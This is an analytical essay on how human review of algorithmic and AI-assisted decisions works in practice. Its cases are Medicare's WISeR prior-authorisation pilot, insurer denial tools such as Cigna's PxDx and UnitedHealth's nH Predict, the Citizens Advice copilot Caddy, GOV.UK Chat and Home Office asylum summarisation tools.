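Most insurers keep the details of this process private, but the rules are public for WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a pilot in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The pilot has applied to selected services in six states since 1 January 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has assigned a technology company to each state to handle coverage requests.

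CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes how the company handles a doctor's request to provide a treatment, such as a steroid injection for back pain. The company first checks that the request names a covered service, an eligible provider and a valid Medicare number. If any of these is wrong, it dismisses the request without considering medical need. Otherwise, it uses software and clinical staff to compare the documents with Medicare's coverage criteria. If the request meets them, the company issues a provisional approval valid for 120 days. If the request seems not to meet them, a clinician must review it and confirm this before the company refuses it.

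The company normally has three days to send its decision, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. A refusal letter must explain the decision in detail. The doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the condition. But to appeal formally, she has to give the injection, submit the claim and wait for Medicare to deny it, so she treats the patient without knowing who will pay.

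### How volume sets the minutes

Private insurers handle far more requests. In 2023, companies offering Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, decided nearly 50 million prior-authorisation requests and denied 3.2 million, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. If physicians spent ten minutes on every request, they would need 8.3 million hours, or about 4,600 people working 1,800 hours a year. Reviewing only the denials would take about 300 people, which is a strong reason to let software or junior staff clear the approvals.

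The time a physician has for each denial depends on how many physicians the insurer pays. A physician with 48 denials to sign in an eight-hour day has ten minutes for each. With 480 she has one minute, and with 28,800 she has one second.

### Cigna's batch denials

Patients suing the insurer Cigna allege that a system called PxDx allowed its doctors to deny claims in batches at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's summary of the complaint. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum had reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

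Cigna disputes critics' description of PxDx. It says the system matches codes on claims for common, fairly cheap tests and procedures, does not use AI, and runs after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care. The company is still fighting the lawsuit.

Its reply has some merit. If a rule says that Medicare or an insurer does not cover a test for a given diagnosis, a physician may have little to add by reading the file. But then the people who wrote the rule made the decision, and they are the ones to question. A physician who signs a denial in one second cannot have checked whether the clinic entered the wrong code or the patient had an unusual reason for the test. A patient who has already had the treatment may be billed for it.

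### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate leads a class action that accuses the company of treating the algorithm's estimates as limits and letting them override doctors.

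According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and about 90% of those who did won. The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is based on this tiny, unrepresentative group. By the complaint's figures, appeals reversed about 0.18% of all denials. Nobody re-examined the 99.8% that were not appealed, so those could have been mostly right or mostly wrong.

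Patients or doctors appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage prior-authorisation denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed roughly one denial in ten. For skilled-nursing stays, federal investigators found that plans reversed 97% of the appealed denials that naviHealth had processed. Some reversals may have happened because documents arrived late rather than because the first decision was bad. Even so, a reviewer whose denials are nearly always reversed on appeal has probably also signed many wrong denials that nobody appealed.

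HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average, a case manager could give one patient extra days only by shortening another patient's stay. However well trained she was, she would lack the authority to disagree with the algorithm, and that authority is one of the four conditions for meaningful review.

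UnitedHealth has said since 2023 that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care and does not make coverage decisions, which it says follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The court has not yet decided who is right. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed some claims but allowed those for breach of contract. The Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains that these claims depend on UnitedHealthcare's promise to members that physicians and other clinical staff would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that nH Predict made those decisions, and may not need to prove that it is inaccurate.

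UnitedHealth tried to limit the evidence to whether its nH Predict tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused, and on 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a much wider set of documents, as ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports. The documents cover how UnitedHealth built nH Predict, whether it meant the tool to replace physicians, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth.

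The company has since tried to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has accepted. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objects that the deadline passed more than a year earlier. By September 2026, the court had not certified a class. Certification would extend the case from a few families to a large group of members. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

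### Three sets of rules

California, Arizona and Medicare have all responded to such concerns by requiring a clinician to review denials, but they define the review very differently.

| | California's SB 1120 | Arizona's HB 2175 | Medicare's WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must review a medical denial | A licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issue | The insurer's medical director | A licensed clinician working with the technology company |
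| What the reviewer must consider | The doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | Unspecified, but not solely someone else's recommendation | The request and its documents, against Medicare's criteria |
| May software deny alone? | No, and it may not delay or modify care | No | No, though dismissals need no medical review |
| May software approve alone? | No explicit ban | No explicit ban | The rules require a clinician only for refusals of prior authorisation |
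| Who checks compliance | State regulators, who can inspect the tools | The act adds no check | CMS, through audits and payment |

State of California's *California SB 1120* (2024), the most specific of these rules, forbids insurers to let software base a determination "solely on a group dataset", which would rule out deciding one patient's case solely on a forecast from six million others. An insurer that denies coverage must send the patient a clear explanation, including the criteria and clinical reasons, and give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The health plan regulator checks compliance in its regular surveys and can impose penalties. California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) confirms that the insurers the department regulates must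 also open their tools to inspection.

SB 1120 is slightly unclear about whether software may approve care. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care but does not mention approvals. The bill's next sentence says that only a licensed professional may make "a determination of medical necessity", which could include approvals. But that sentence refers back to a clause that restricts only denials and modifications, and another clause refers to approvals by ordinary health plan staff, so it seems more likely that approvals do not require a licensed professional.

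The version of Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) that passed the House would have barred insurers from using AI to deny care for any reason involving medical judgement. The version the governor signed does not mention AI. Since July 2026, it has required the medical director to review each medical denial individually, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. This wording has the advantage of covering a spreadsheet or a nurse's recommendation as well as a language model. But the act does not specify what the director has to read, and a director who glances at one page of the file could claim not to have relied solely on the software. Reviewing 20,000 denials a year for five minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours of a physician's time, and the act does not require insurers to pay for those hours.

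Arizona law already required a licensed medical director to sign and explain denials of prior authorisation. It also lets patients appeal to the insurer and then to an independent reviewer, whose decision does not depend on the first physician's diligence. Neither state's act would have helped Gene Lokken much, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

### What the WISeR companies earn from a refusal

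WISeR's written rules provide the most oversight, but its financial incentive is also the most awkward. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company can earn a share of the money Medicare saves when it refuses a request that does not meet the criteria. CMS audits the company's decisions, reduces its pay for poor accuracy or lateness, and withholds or recovers the payment if an appeal overturns the refusal. The company earns only one payment per patient for each service and bears the cost of every resubmission, so it has a reason to decide correctly the first time.

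The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the WISeR pilot, says that the companies receive up to 20% of the savings from refusals and that low quality scores cut their payments by only 5% to 10%. Refusing a $1,000 service could then earn a company up to $200. If challenges followed the Medicare Advantage pattern, the company would lose the payment for about one refusal in ten and keep an average of up to about $180. Challenges work as a safeguard only if doctors make them much more often than in Medicare Advantage, which they may do because resubmission is free and unlimited.

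*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies about problems in the pilot's first months. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. CMS questioned the pattern of denials at Virtix, in Washington, and complained of blank or incomplete letters. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

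According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more requests than it approved. A high refusal rate is suspicious when the company profits from it, but it does not prove that the refusals were wrong. CMS chose the services under review because it suspected waste. Average spending per service on skin substitutes, which are used to treat wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

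Use of the services has fallen. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%. The researchers could not tell whether patients lost wasteful care or care they needed. To find out, CMS would have to give a sample of refused requests to independent physicians who did not know the original decision. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, so the pilot continues for now.

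### Letting software approve but not deny

All three sets of rules allow a design in which software approves clear cases by itself and sends the rest to a clinician, and only the clinician can deny them. The reasoning is that a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, whereas a wrong denial can harm a patient's health. The design also gives most patients quick answers and lets physicians spend their time on the cases where they might refuse care.

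Letting software approve requests can give physicians more time to review the ones it recommends denying. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,000 meet the criteria, and has 150 hours of physician time. If physicians read every request, they have 54 seconds for each. If software approves 8,500 requests, 200 of them wrongly, and recommends denying the other 1,500, physicians can spend six minutes on each recommended denial. Of those 1,500 requests, 700 should be approved.

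The physicians' miss rate determines how many of those 700 patients get their care. If physicians let through 30% of the wrong recommendations, they deny 210 patients who qualify. If they miss two thirds, as doctors did with errors in drafted patient replies, they deny 467. The rule that a clinician must sign is the same in both cases. Physicians also may not keep the extra time. If an insurer cut their hours by 85% because the software had taken 85% of the requests, they would again have 54 seconds for each remaining request.

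The queue may also influence the reviewer. Every case in it has already failed a check, so she may start by looking for a reason to refuse. An insurer could test for this by mixing in some unmarked requests that the software would have approved. If physicians deny those too, the queue is shaping their judgement. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics of WISeR also worry about automation bias, especially among clinicians with heavy workloads. An insurer could try to limit it by hiding the recommendation until the physician has recorded her own view, though reviews would take somewhat longer.

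Nobody reviews the 200 wrong approvals. Some of those patients will face the risks of an unnecessary operation, and clinics may learn which phrases get a request approved. Random checks of approved requests would catch some of these problems. A patient whose request sits in the queue for a week also goes without treatment for that week, even if a physician then approves it.

Partial approvals are easier to overlook than outright denials. If a doctor asks for 40 days of rehabilitation and software approves 19, it has refused 21 days, even if the insurer's system records an approval. California addresses this by also barring software from modifying care. An insurer that follows this design outside California should let software approve only the exact care the doctor requested, and should treat ending payment for ongoing care as a denial.

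### Reconstructing a decision two years later

Suppose a patient challenges in 2028 a denial that a physician signed on 3 March 2026. By then her medical record has grown, the insurer has revised its criteria and the supplier has updated the software. Running her request again would show what the insurer would decide in 2028. To reconstruct the original decision, it needs to have saved:

- the request and every document and data field available that day, with the time each arrived;
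- the coverage criteria then in force, and the version and settings of the software;
- the recommendation itself, with any score or explanation, as the physician saw it;
- the physician's name and qualifications, which documents she opened and when, her decision and her own reasons;
- the letter the patient received, and any resubmission, appeal or reversal that followed.

The insurer has to store the recommendation because running the model again may not reproduce it. A language model can give different answers to the same question, even if it hasn't been updated. The times matter because a physical therapist's note that arrived on 4 March cannot have informed a decision made on 3 March, and an insurer should not be able to cite it as a reason for that decision.

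The physician's reasons are the hardest part of a denial record to trust. If software drafts them and she clicks to accept, the file will contain a fluent clinical explanation whether or not she read anything. The record should show which words she wrote or changed. Opening and signing times can reveal a one-second review, although a window left open for ten minutes does not prove anyone was reading.

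California's denial letter includes several of these items, such as the criteria, the clinical reasons and a person to call. The law lets regulators inspect an insurer's tools but does not expressly require the insurer to keep old versions. WISeR gives each request a tracking number that links it to the decision and the claim, but nobody can tell from the number alone why a request was denied. Keeping full records costs money and means storing more sensitive health data for longer. But without them, a court or regulator has to rely on what the insurer says its physicians usually do.

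### A proposal for Medicaid

Good records also make it possible to find errors that no single patient could notice. *FairCare Verification* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Y. Tony Yang, proposes a way to find such errors in Medicaid, the joint federal and state insurance programme for people with low incomes. States pay private companies to manage much of this care, and those companies use algorithms for tasks including prior authorisation. In California, SB 1120 applies to these Medicaid plans only if the state gets any federal approval it needs.

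Yang argues that civil-rights enforcement relies mainly on individual complaints, while an algorithm's harm may be visible only as a pattern across many patients. A wheelchair user who is denied coverage cannot tell whether the software refuses people with disabilities more often than others. His two main proposals are "Community Algorithmic Impact Statements" and "Nursing-Led AI Audit Brigades". He would also add rights to an explanation and an appeal, and contract terms that restrict what companies can do with patients' data. Federal agencies and states could introduce these changes under existing powers, through guidance, certification standards and state contracts with insurers.

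Nurses are well suited to some of this auditing because they see what happens to patients when equipment or home care does not arrive. They would need access to the insurer's records, protection from its management, and a specialist's help with some clinical questions. No state has yet shown that such audits reduce wrong denials. A state could test them at low cost by having nurses and physicians reassess a few hundred signed denials, including some that patients never appealed, without seeing the software's recommendations.

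## Caddy, an advice assistant whose answers a supervisor approves

Caddy is a copilot for advisers at Citizens Advice, a network of about 250 local charities in England and Wales that gives free help with benefits, debt, housing and other problems. A supervisor checks every answer and gains nothing by approving a wrong one, whereas an insurer saves money when its physician signs a wrong denial. Caddy therefore shows more clearly how much protection a well-meaning expert's checks provide. One of the charities, Citizens Advice Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford in Greater Manchester, developed the prototype with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government unit that builds AI tools for public services. UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant* reports that they introduced it at two centres first.

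### From the adviser's question to the client

Suppose a woman who lives alone calls because her employer has cut her hours and she can't pay her council tax. Before Caddy, a trainee who was unsure how to advise her would message a supervisor, who identified the legal issues and suggested what to do, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. Now the trainee types the question into the office's existing chat software. Caddy searches two approved sources, the government website GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own knowledge base, and a language model drafts an answer with links to the relevant pages.

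A supervisor sees the draft before the trainee does. She can edit it or add context before pressing thumbs up or thumbs down. If she approves it, the trainee receives the draft with the supervisor's additions and explains it to the client in her own words. If she rejects it, the trainee sees only the supervisor's comments, according to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*.

Hiding rejected drafts is sensible because it keeps wrong answers from swaying the trainee. The client also gets the answer from a person who can ask about her circumstances and notice if she is confused. But the supervisor isn't on the call, so if the trainee forgets to type that the client's income has fallen, the supervisor may approve an answer that doesn't fit the client's situation.

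Clients may not know that an adviser is using AI, so they may have no reason to ask which pages Caddy searched. Stanford Law School lists transparency among the project's principles, but this means only that advisers know when they are using AI-generated information. In a Sky News report republished by Newsio (2025), Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, presented it as an advantage that callers don't see the tool.

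### What the trial measured

i.AI has announced initial results from a randomised controlled trial. According to i.AI's project summary *Caddy*, 80% of Caddy's answers were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, and it took about four minutes to generate an answer, have it validated and return it. Advisers with access to Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results come from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, and that i.AI's Andreas Varotsis called them "not perfect".

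UKAuthority also words the last result differently, reporting that advisers were more likely to *say* they could resolve the issue. An adviser can say this when the call ends, but it may take weeks to find out whether the council reduced the client's bill.

Both ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying percentages. If confidence doubled, the share of advisers who were confident could have been 10% without Caddy and 20% with it, or 45% and 90%. More confidence is good only if the answers are right. Most physicians in Biro's simulation trusted the AI drafts but missed most of the flawed ones.

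The reported time saving depends on what was measured. Stanford Law School reports that response times fell from ten minutes to four, a 60% reduction that it describes as 50%. Newsio reports that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. A shorter wait for an answer and a shorter call are different benefits, and a client with several connected problems might be better off with a longer call.

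i.AI does not appear to have published a full report of the trial. Its summary gives no confidence intervals and does not say how many advisers took part, or whether the researchers randomised advisers, offices or calls. The number of advisers matters because a thousand calls handled by twenty people say much less about advisers' confidence than a thousand calls handled by five hundred.

### Why 80% approval is not 80% accuracy

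The share of Caddy's answers that supervisors approve may differ from the share that are correct, because supervisors may rewrite a correct draft that is too long or approve a wrong one that looks right. Stanford Law School treats the two as the same, stating that supervisors approved 80% of the answers and that Caddy was therefore correct eight times out of ten.

With e for the error rate and m for the miss rate as before, let f be the share of correct drafts that supervisors revise or reject. The approval rate is then

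A = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e × m.

The table shows some combinations that produce an approval rate of 80%. They are hypothetical because i.AI has not published e, m or f.

| Wrong drafts that supervisors approve (m) | Correct drafts they revise or reject (f) | Drafts that are wrong (e) | Approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| None | None | 20% | 0% |
| One third | 10% | 18% | 7% |
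| One third | None | 30% | 12.5% |
| Two thirds | None | 60% | 50% |

The last row is unlikely, because advisers would surely notice if half of their answers were wrong. But the approval rate alone can't rule it out. Careless supervisors would make Caddy look better, since they would approve more answers.

Supervisors are especially likely to miss an error if they rely on the same information as Caddy. Suppose Caddy finds the page about the 25% council tax discount for people who live alone, but not the one about reductions for people on low incomes. It drafts an accurate answer about the discount. The supervisor opens the link, sees that the page supports the draft and approves it, and the client never hears about the other reduction. If a page were outdated, the draft would be wrong but would still match the source the supervisor checks. Experienced supervisors will often know enough to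 correct such drafts, but the links won't help them notice the problem.

Stanford Law School reports that, in the pilot, Caddy's two sources were not always comprehensive, particularly on specialised welfare and debt questions, and that vague questions produced poorer answers. These problems help explain why supervisors did not approve some drafts, but they could also have affected some of the drafts they did approve.

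To settle the matter, Citizens Advice would need a check that is independent of Caddy's draft. It could take a random sample of approved answers and give specialists each client's circumstances, preferably from a recording of the call, without showing them the draft, the links or the supervisor's decision. The specialists would write their own answers, using legislation and other sources as well as the two websites Caddy uses. Other specialists would then compare these with the approved answers and mark any difference that would change what the client should do.

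A sample of 400 would measure an error rate of 10% to within about three percentage points. Writing the answers would take 200 hours at half an hour each, which is a lot for one local charity but modest for a tool intended for the whole network. The sample should also include calls handled without Caddy, because advisers made mistakes before it existed. A 7% error rate would be an improvement if the old rate was 15%.

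### How the supervisor became a bottleneck

Supervisors were overstretched before the pilot, and Caddy was supposed to relieve them. It shortens the work on each answer, because a supervisor can read a draft faster than she can research a question. But it may give her more answers to handle. Trainees used to bring her complex cases, whereas every question put to Caddy reaches her, including easy ones that trainees might otherwise have looked up themselves.

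Suppose a supervisor used to answer ten hard questions a shift, at five minutes each. If checking an answer from Caddy takes her only two minutes, but advisers now ask it 30 questions a shift, her work rises from 50 minutes to 60. Advisers also have to wait for her approval while the client is on the phone. In the pilot, some advisers asked to be allowed to approve low-risk answers themselves.

A bottleneck also harms people who never reach an adviser. *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey by AdviceUK, a body for independent advice services, of its members. Of the organisations that responded, 51% had turned clients away in the past year because they lacked capacity. The publication also includes a national poll in which 35% of UK adults said they had used an AI tool for advice or information on problems such as money, benefits or housing. Some clients who can't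 reach an adviser will presumably ask a chatbot instead and get an answer that nobody has checked.

In March 2025, an audience member asked Stuart Pearson of the Greater Manchester charity whether the supervisor's role was an unnecessary step. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) reports that he called it a crucial safeguard but said the team planned to automate consistently correct responses. Stanford Law School describes two proposals from the same month. Experienced advisers could approve Caddy's answers themselves, and Citizens Advice could build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that need no further review.

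### Advisers who approve their own answers

Advisers seem to approve some of Caddy's answers themselves. i.AI's project summary says that advisers and supervisors "always" review Caddy's output, but i.AI's *Building better frontline services*, a later page, says only that the tool "routes responses for human checks when needed". By then, Caddy was supporting more than 40 offices, and over 70 more were on the waiting list. *Seeing the System*, a 2026 socio-legal study of Caddy by Macleod and Austin, says of AI-supported advice that "supervisors review exceptions; advisers authorise outputs". Bruce Austin works at the charity that built Caddy, so this description probably reflects how offices use it. None of these sources says when the rule changed, which advisers may approve answers or what counts as an exception.

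Unlike a supervisor, an adviser who approves Caddy's answer herself has talked to the client. She may remember, for example, that the client lives alone on a low income, and notice that the answer covers only half of the problem. But she asked Caddy because she was unsure, and she may not realise if she phrased the question badly. Self-approval is faster than asking a supervisor, but it means that no second person uses their own knowledge to check the answer.

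Self-approval also shifts accountability from the supervisor, who could be asked to justify the answer, to the adviser. The adviser is then solely accountable unless the office makes someone responsible for deciding who may approve what. That decision matters most in regulated fields. SCVO reports that the charity reconciled Caddy with the accreditation required for immigration advice by arguing that a supervisor at an accredited organisation validates every response. An office that let advisers approve immigration answers themselves could no longer rely on that argument.

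Macleod and Austin say a meaningful review of AI-supported advice requires that reviewers have access to the sources and their dates, understand the system's limits, can reject an answer or escalate uncertainty, and leave an auditable record of what they saw and did. These conditions overlap with those van de Sande and colleagues set for doctors, which are knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene. Source dates are a useful addition, since an adviser can't tell from a well-written answer that its source is two years old. The list omits time, which advisers and supervisors seem to lack most.

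The study uses "assemblage mapping", examining Caddy as an arrangement of people, documents, software and records instead of as a single tool. This widens the view of who is responsible to include the people who choose the sources, update them, and write the instructions that determine how certain an answer sounds. If Caddy uses an outdated page and gives an adviser a wrong answer that she believes, the person who maintains the page can do more to prevent the next error than she can. Macleod and Austin therefore want logs to record the question, the sources retrieved, the model and instructions used, what the adviser saw or edited, and whether she asked for supervision.

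Professional regulation may not fill the gap. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised professionals. Much welfare advice falls outside them, even though it can affect someone's home or income. The study describes these problems but does not measure how often advisers open the sources or how well Caddy's logs work.

### A bank of vetted answers

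The bank of vetted answers does not seem to exist yet. At present, a supervisor approves each answer for one client's question. With a bank, an expert would approve a text once and Caddy could reuse it thousands of times, much as a website shows the same text to many readers.

The expert could spend an hour on each text instead of a minute or two, which should make the text itself more reliable. But no text is right for every client. An accurate explanation of the discount for people who live alone is bad advice for a woman whose adult son has just moved in. A mistake in a text would also affect every client who received it before someone corrected it.

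To preserve accountability, each entry would need a named owner, a date for the next check and a note of whom it applies to. Someone would also have to be responsible for the software that matches questions to entries. Utah reduces doctors' review of prescription renewals one class of medicine at a time, and Citizens Advice could similarly start with narrow topics whose rules rarely change.

Stanford Law School notes that such a bank could support a chatbot that answers clients directly. The Greater Manchester charity has already built one, Sparky, for energy advice. Its nomination in Citizens Advice's *Conference Awards Shortlist 2025* (2025) calls Sparky a "human-in-the-loop" system, but Sparky answers general questions instantly at any hour and passes only complex queries from vulnerable users to an adviser, so no human is in the loop for everyone else. This departs from the Caddy project's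 original principle that clients must always speak to a human. The nomination also mentions talks with the national organisation about a "client facing Caddy".

### GOV.UK Chat, which has no reviewer

The UK government has gone further with GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot built by the Government Digital Service (GDS) that answers the public's questions about tax, benefits, visas and other government matters. It quietly launched to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026. By mid-May it had handled more than 15,000 questions from over 7,800 people, according to Hargrove's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

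That is about 300 questions a day. At Caddy's four minutes per answer, including waiting time, checking them all would take up to 20 hours a day, which a small team could do. It would be impossible on the scale of the tax authority, HMRC, which Kyle told Sky News has 100,000 conversations a day, because checking those would take nearly 6,700 hours. Users would also have to wait for a reviewer, whereas Chat replies in 10.7 seconds on average.

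In GOV.UK Chat, several automatic checks take the reviewer's place. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes software that sorts questions by intent, so that Chat can treat a greeting, a request for personal advice and a factual question differently. One filter blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. If GOV.UK covers only part of a question, Chat gives a partial answer or none. Automated monitoring also flags possible safety and quality problems in live conversations for human review. This can improve later answers, but it comes too late for a user who has already acted on the answer they received.

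Users get links to the pages behind each answer and a reminder to check them. They have all the time and authority they need to do so, since nobody forces them to accept an answer, but many lack the knowledge. In a test reported in *Government launches AI chatbot*, the consumer organisation Which? asked Chat whether people start paying tax when they earn £12,570 a year. Chat said they don't, which is correct because tax starts on the next penny, but the answer could mislead someone trying to work out when deductions begin. A user who follows the link will find the same threshold on the page and may still not see why the answer was unhelpful.

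GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers, and count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. This is a better measure than Caddy's approval rate, because the assessors were not deciding under pressure whether to release an answer to a waiting client. Many of the inaccurate answers address only part of the question.

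The automated tools include language models as judges, which may make the same mistakes as the model they assess. GDS does not say whether both scores come from the same questions, or how often Chat declined to answer when it scored 76%. Declining hard questions raises the accuracy of the remaining answers. Chat now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% score applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get a flawed one and 12 get none.

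The 90% and 80% figures don't show that GOV.UK Chat is more accurate than Caddy, because advisers bring Caddy the questions they can't answer themselves, while Chat's users include people who could have quickly found the right page on their own. Weinstein compared three legal chatbots for the public and found that the more reliable ones combined curated legal sources with validation by lawyers and explicit warnings to users. Experts evaluate samples of Chat's answers, but users have to check the answers they receive themselves.

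Escalation is the largest gap. GDS found that some people wanted to speak to an adviser with access to their personal information. Chat does not support this, but GDS hopes to add a hand-off to departments' support staff in the longer term.

### What public bodies have to publish about review

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that UK government departments must fill in for algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. Departments must describe their arrangements for human review, required training, and appeals in separate fields, but the standard does not set a minimum level of review.

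GOV.UK Chat's record describes little human oversight. Published in October 2025 by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), it covers a four-week test with up to 2,000 users. Under human review, it says users can see which pages informed an answer and are encouraged to check them. Under training, it describes an introduction that warns new users that answers may be inaccurate. Under appeals, it says the tool neither makes decisions nor assists with them.

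These entries are candid, and readers can learn from them that no official checks an answer before release. But the entry on appeals is too narrow, because a parent who reads that she doesn't qualify for free childcare may never apply, and then has no official decision to appeal. Chat's logs would at least help her show the answer she got from Chat. Which? reports that users can see their conversations for 90 days, and GDS keeps the logs for 12 months.

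The record also omits figures that would show whether checking works. It describes how GDS evaluates answers but gives no accuracy rate, and it does not report how many users open the links. For a tool with professional reviewers, the equivalent figures would be the time spent reviewing each output, the share of outputs that reviewers change, and the errors that an independent check later finds.

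Citizens Advice does not have to follow the standard because it is a network of charities, although Stanford Law School says that the network's approach aligns with it. Even so, a completed record for Caddy would be valuable if its entry on human review specified which answers still go to a supervisor and which advisers may approve their own.

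## AI summaries in asylum decisions

An asylum seeker in the UK never sees the AI-written summary of their interview, although the official deciding the claim may rely on it. That official, called a decision maker or caseworker, must decide whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution in their home country. The caseworker interviews the applicant, often through an interpreter, compares the answers with documents and country information, and writes a decision to grant or refuse protection. The interview transcript can exceed 50 pages.

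The Home Office, the ministry responsible for asylum, gives caseworkers two copilots. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) condenses interview transcripts. The Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) answers typed questions by finding and summarising the ministry's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026).

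Neither tool recommends granting or refusing a claim. The Home Office calls this arrangement "human in the loop" because officials cannot use the tools to decide. The term describes how the decision is made, but not the effect of the summary, which starts to influence an official as soon as she reads it.

### What the pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers small pilots in four decision-making units between May and December 2024. The pilot of the Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool had two phases. Officials with and without each tool logged their own cases and times.

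| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Country policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Would continue using the tool | 65% | 54% |
| Doubted its accuracy | 23% "not fully confident" | 5% "not confident" |

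The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time officials had spent reviewing a transcript, so the average must have fallen from about 72 minutes to 49. But before officials in the pilot saw any summaries, technical specialists read every one and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The 23 minutes do not account for the specialists' time.

None of the summaries showed where in the transcript a statement came from. The designers left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officials said they saved little time as a result. In the survey, 77% (20 people) said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% (11 people) said it gave them the right amount of information.

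The Home Office reports that neither tool appeared to affect the quality of decisions. Its assessors checked a sample from each group and found similar shares satisfactory, but the Home Office does not give the sample sizes. Even if the assessors had checked all 429 cases in the ACS pilot, a gap of about 11 percentage points between the groups could have been due to chance. The pilot could therefore have missed quite a large decline in quality.

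Fairness received even less testing. Outcomes did not differ significantly for the most common nationality, but the ACS pilot had too few cases to test every other characteristic. The Home Office did not publish a breakdown of the 9% by nationality or language. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group, warns of extra misinterpretation when the model summarises interviews with people whose first language is not English.

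The Home Office asked officials whether they relied too heavily on the summaries. No interviewee thought a summary had influenced their decision, but people are poor judges of such influence. The physicians who missed most of the planted errors in AI-drafted replies, for example, still trusted the replies.

### From the pilot to every caseworker

The Home Office gave APS to all asylum decision makers by July 2025 and ACS in April 2026. That month, a member of Parliament asked how it would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In *Asylum*, the minister, Norris (2026), answered that decision makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, that quality checks cover whether they have considered every document, and that staff can report errors to an inbox. He did not describe any check of the summaries before use.

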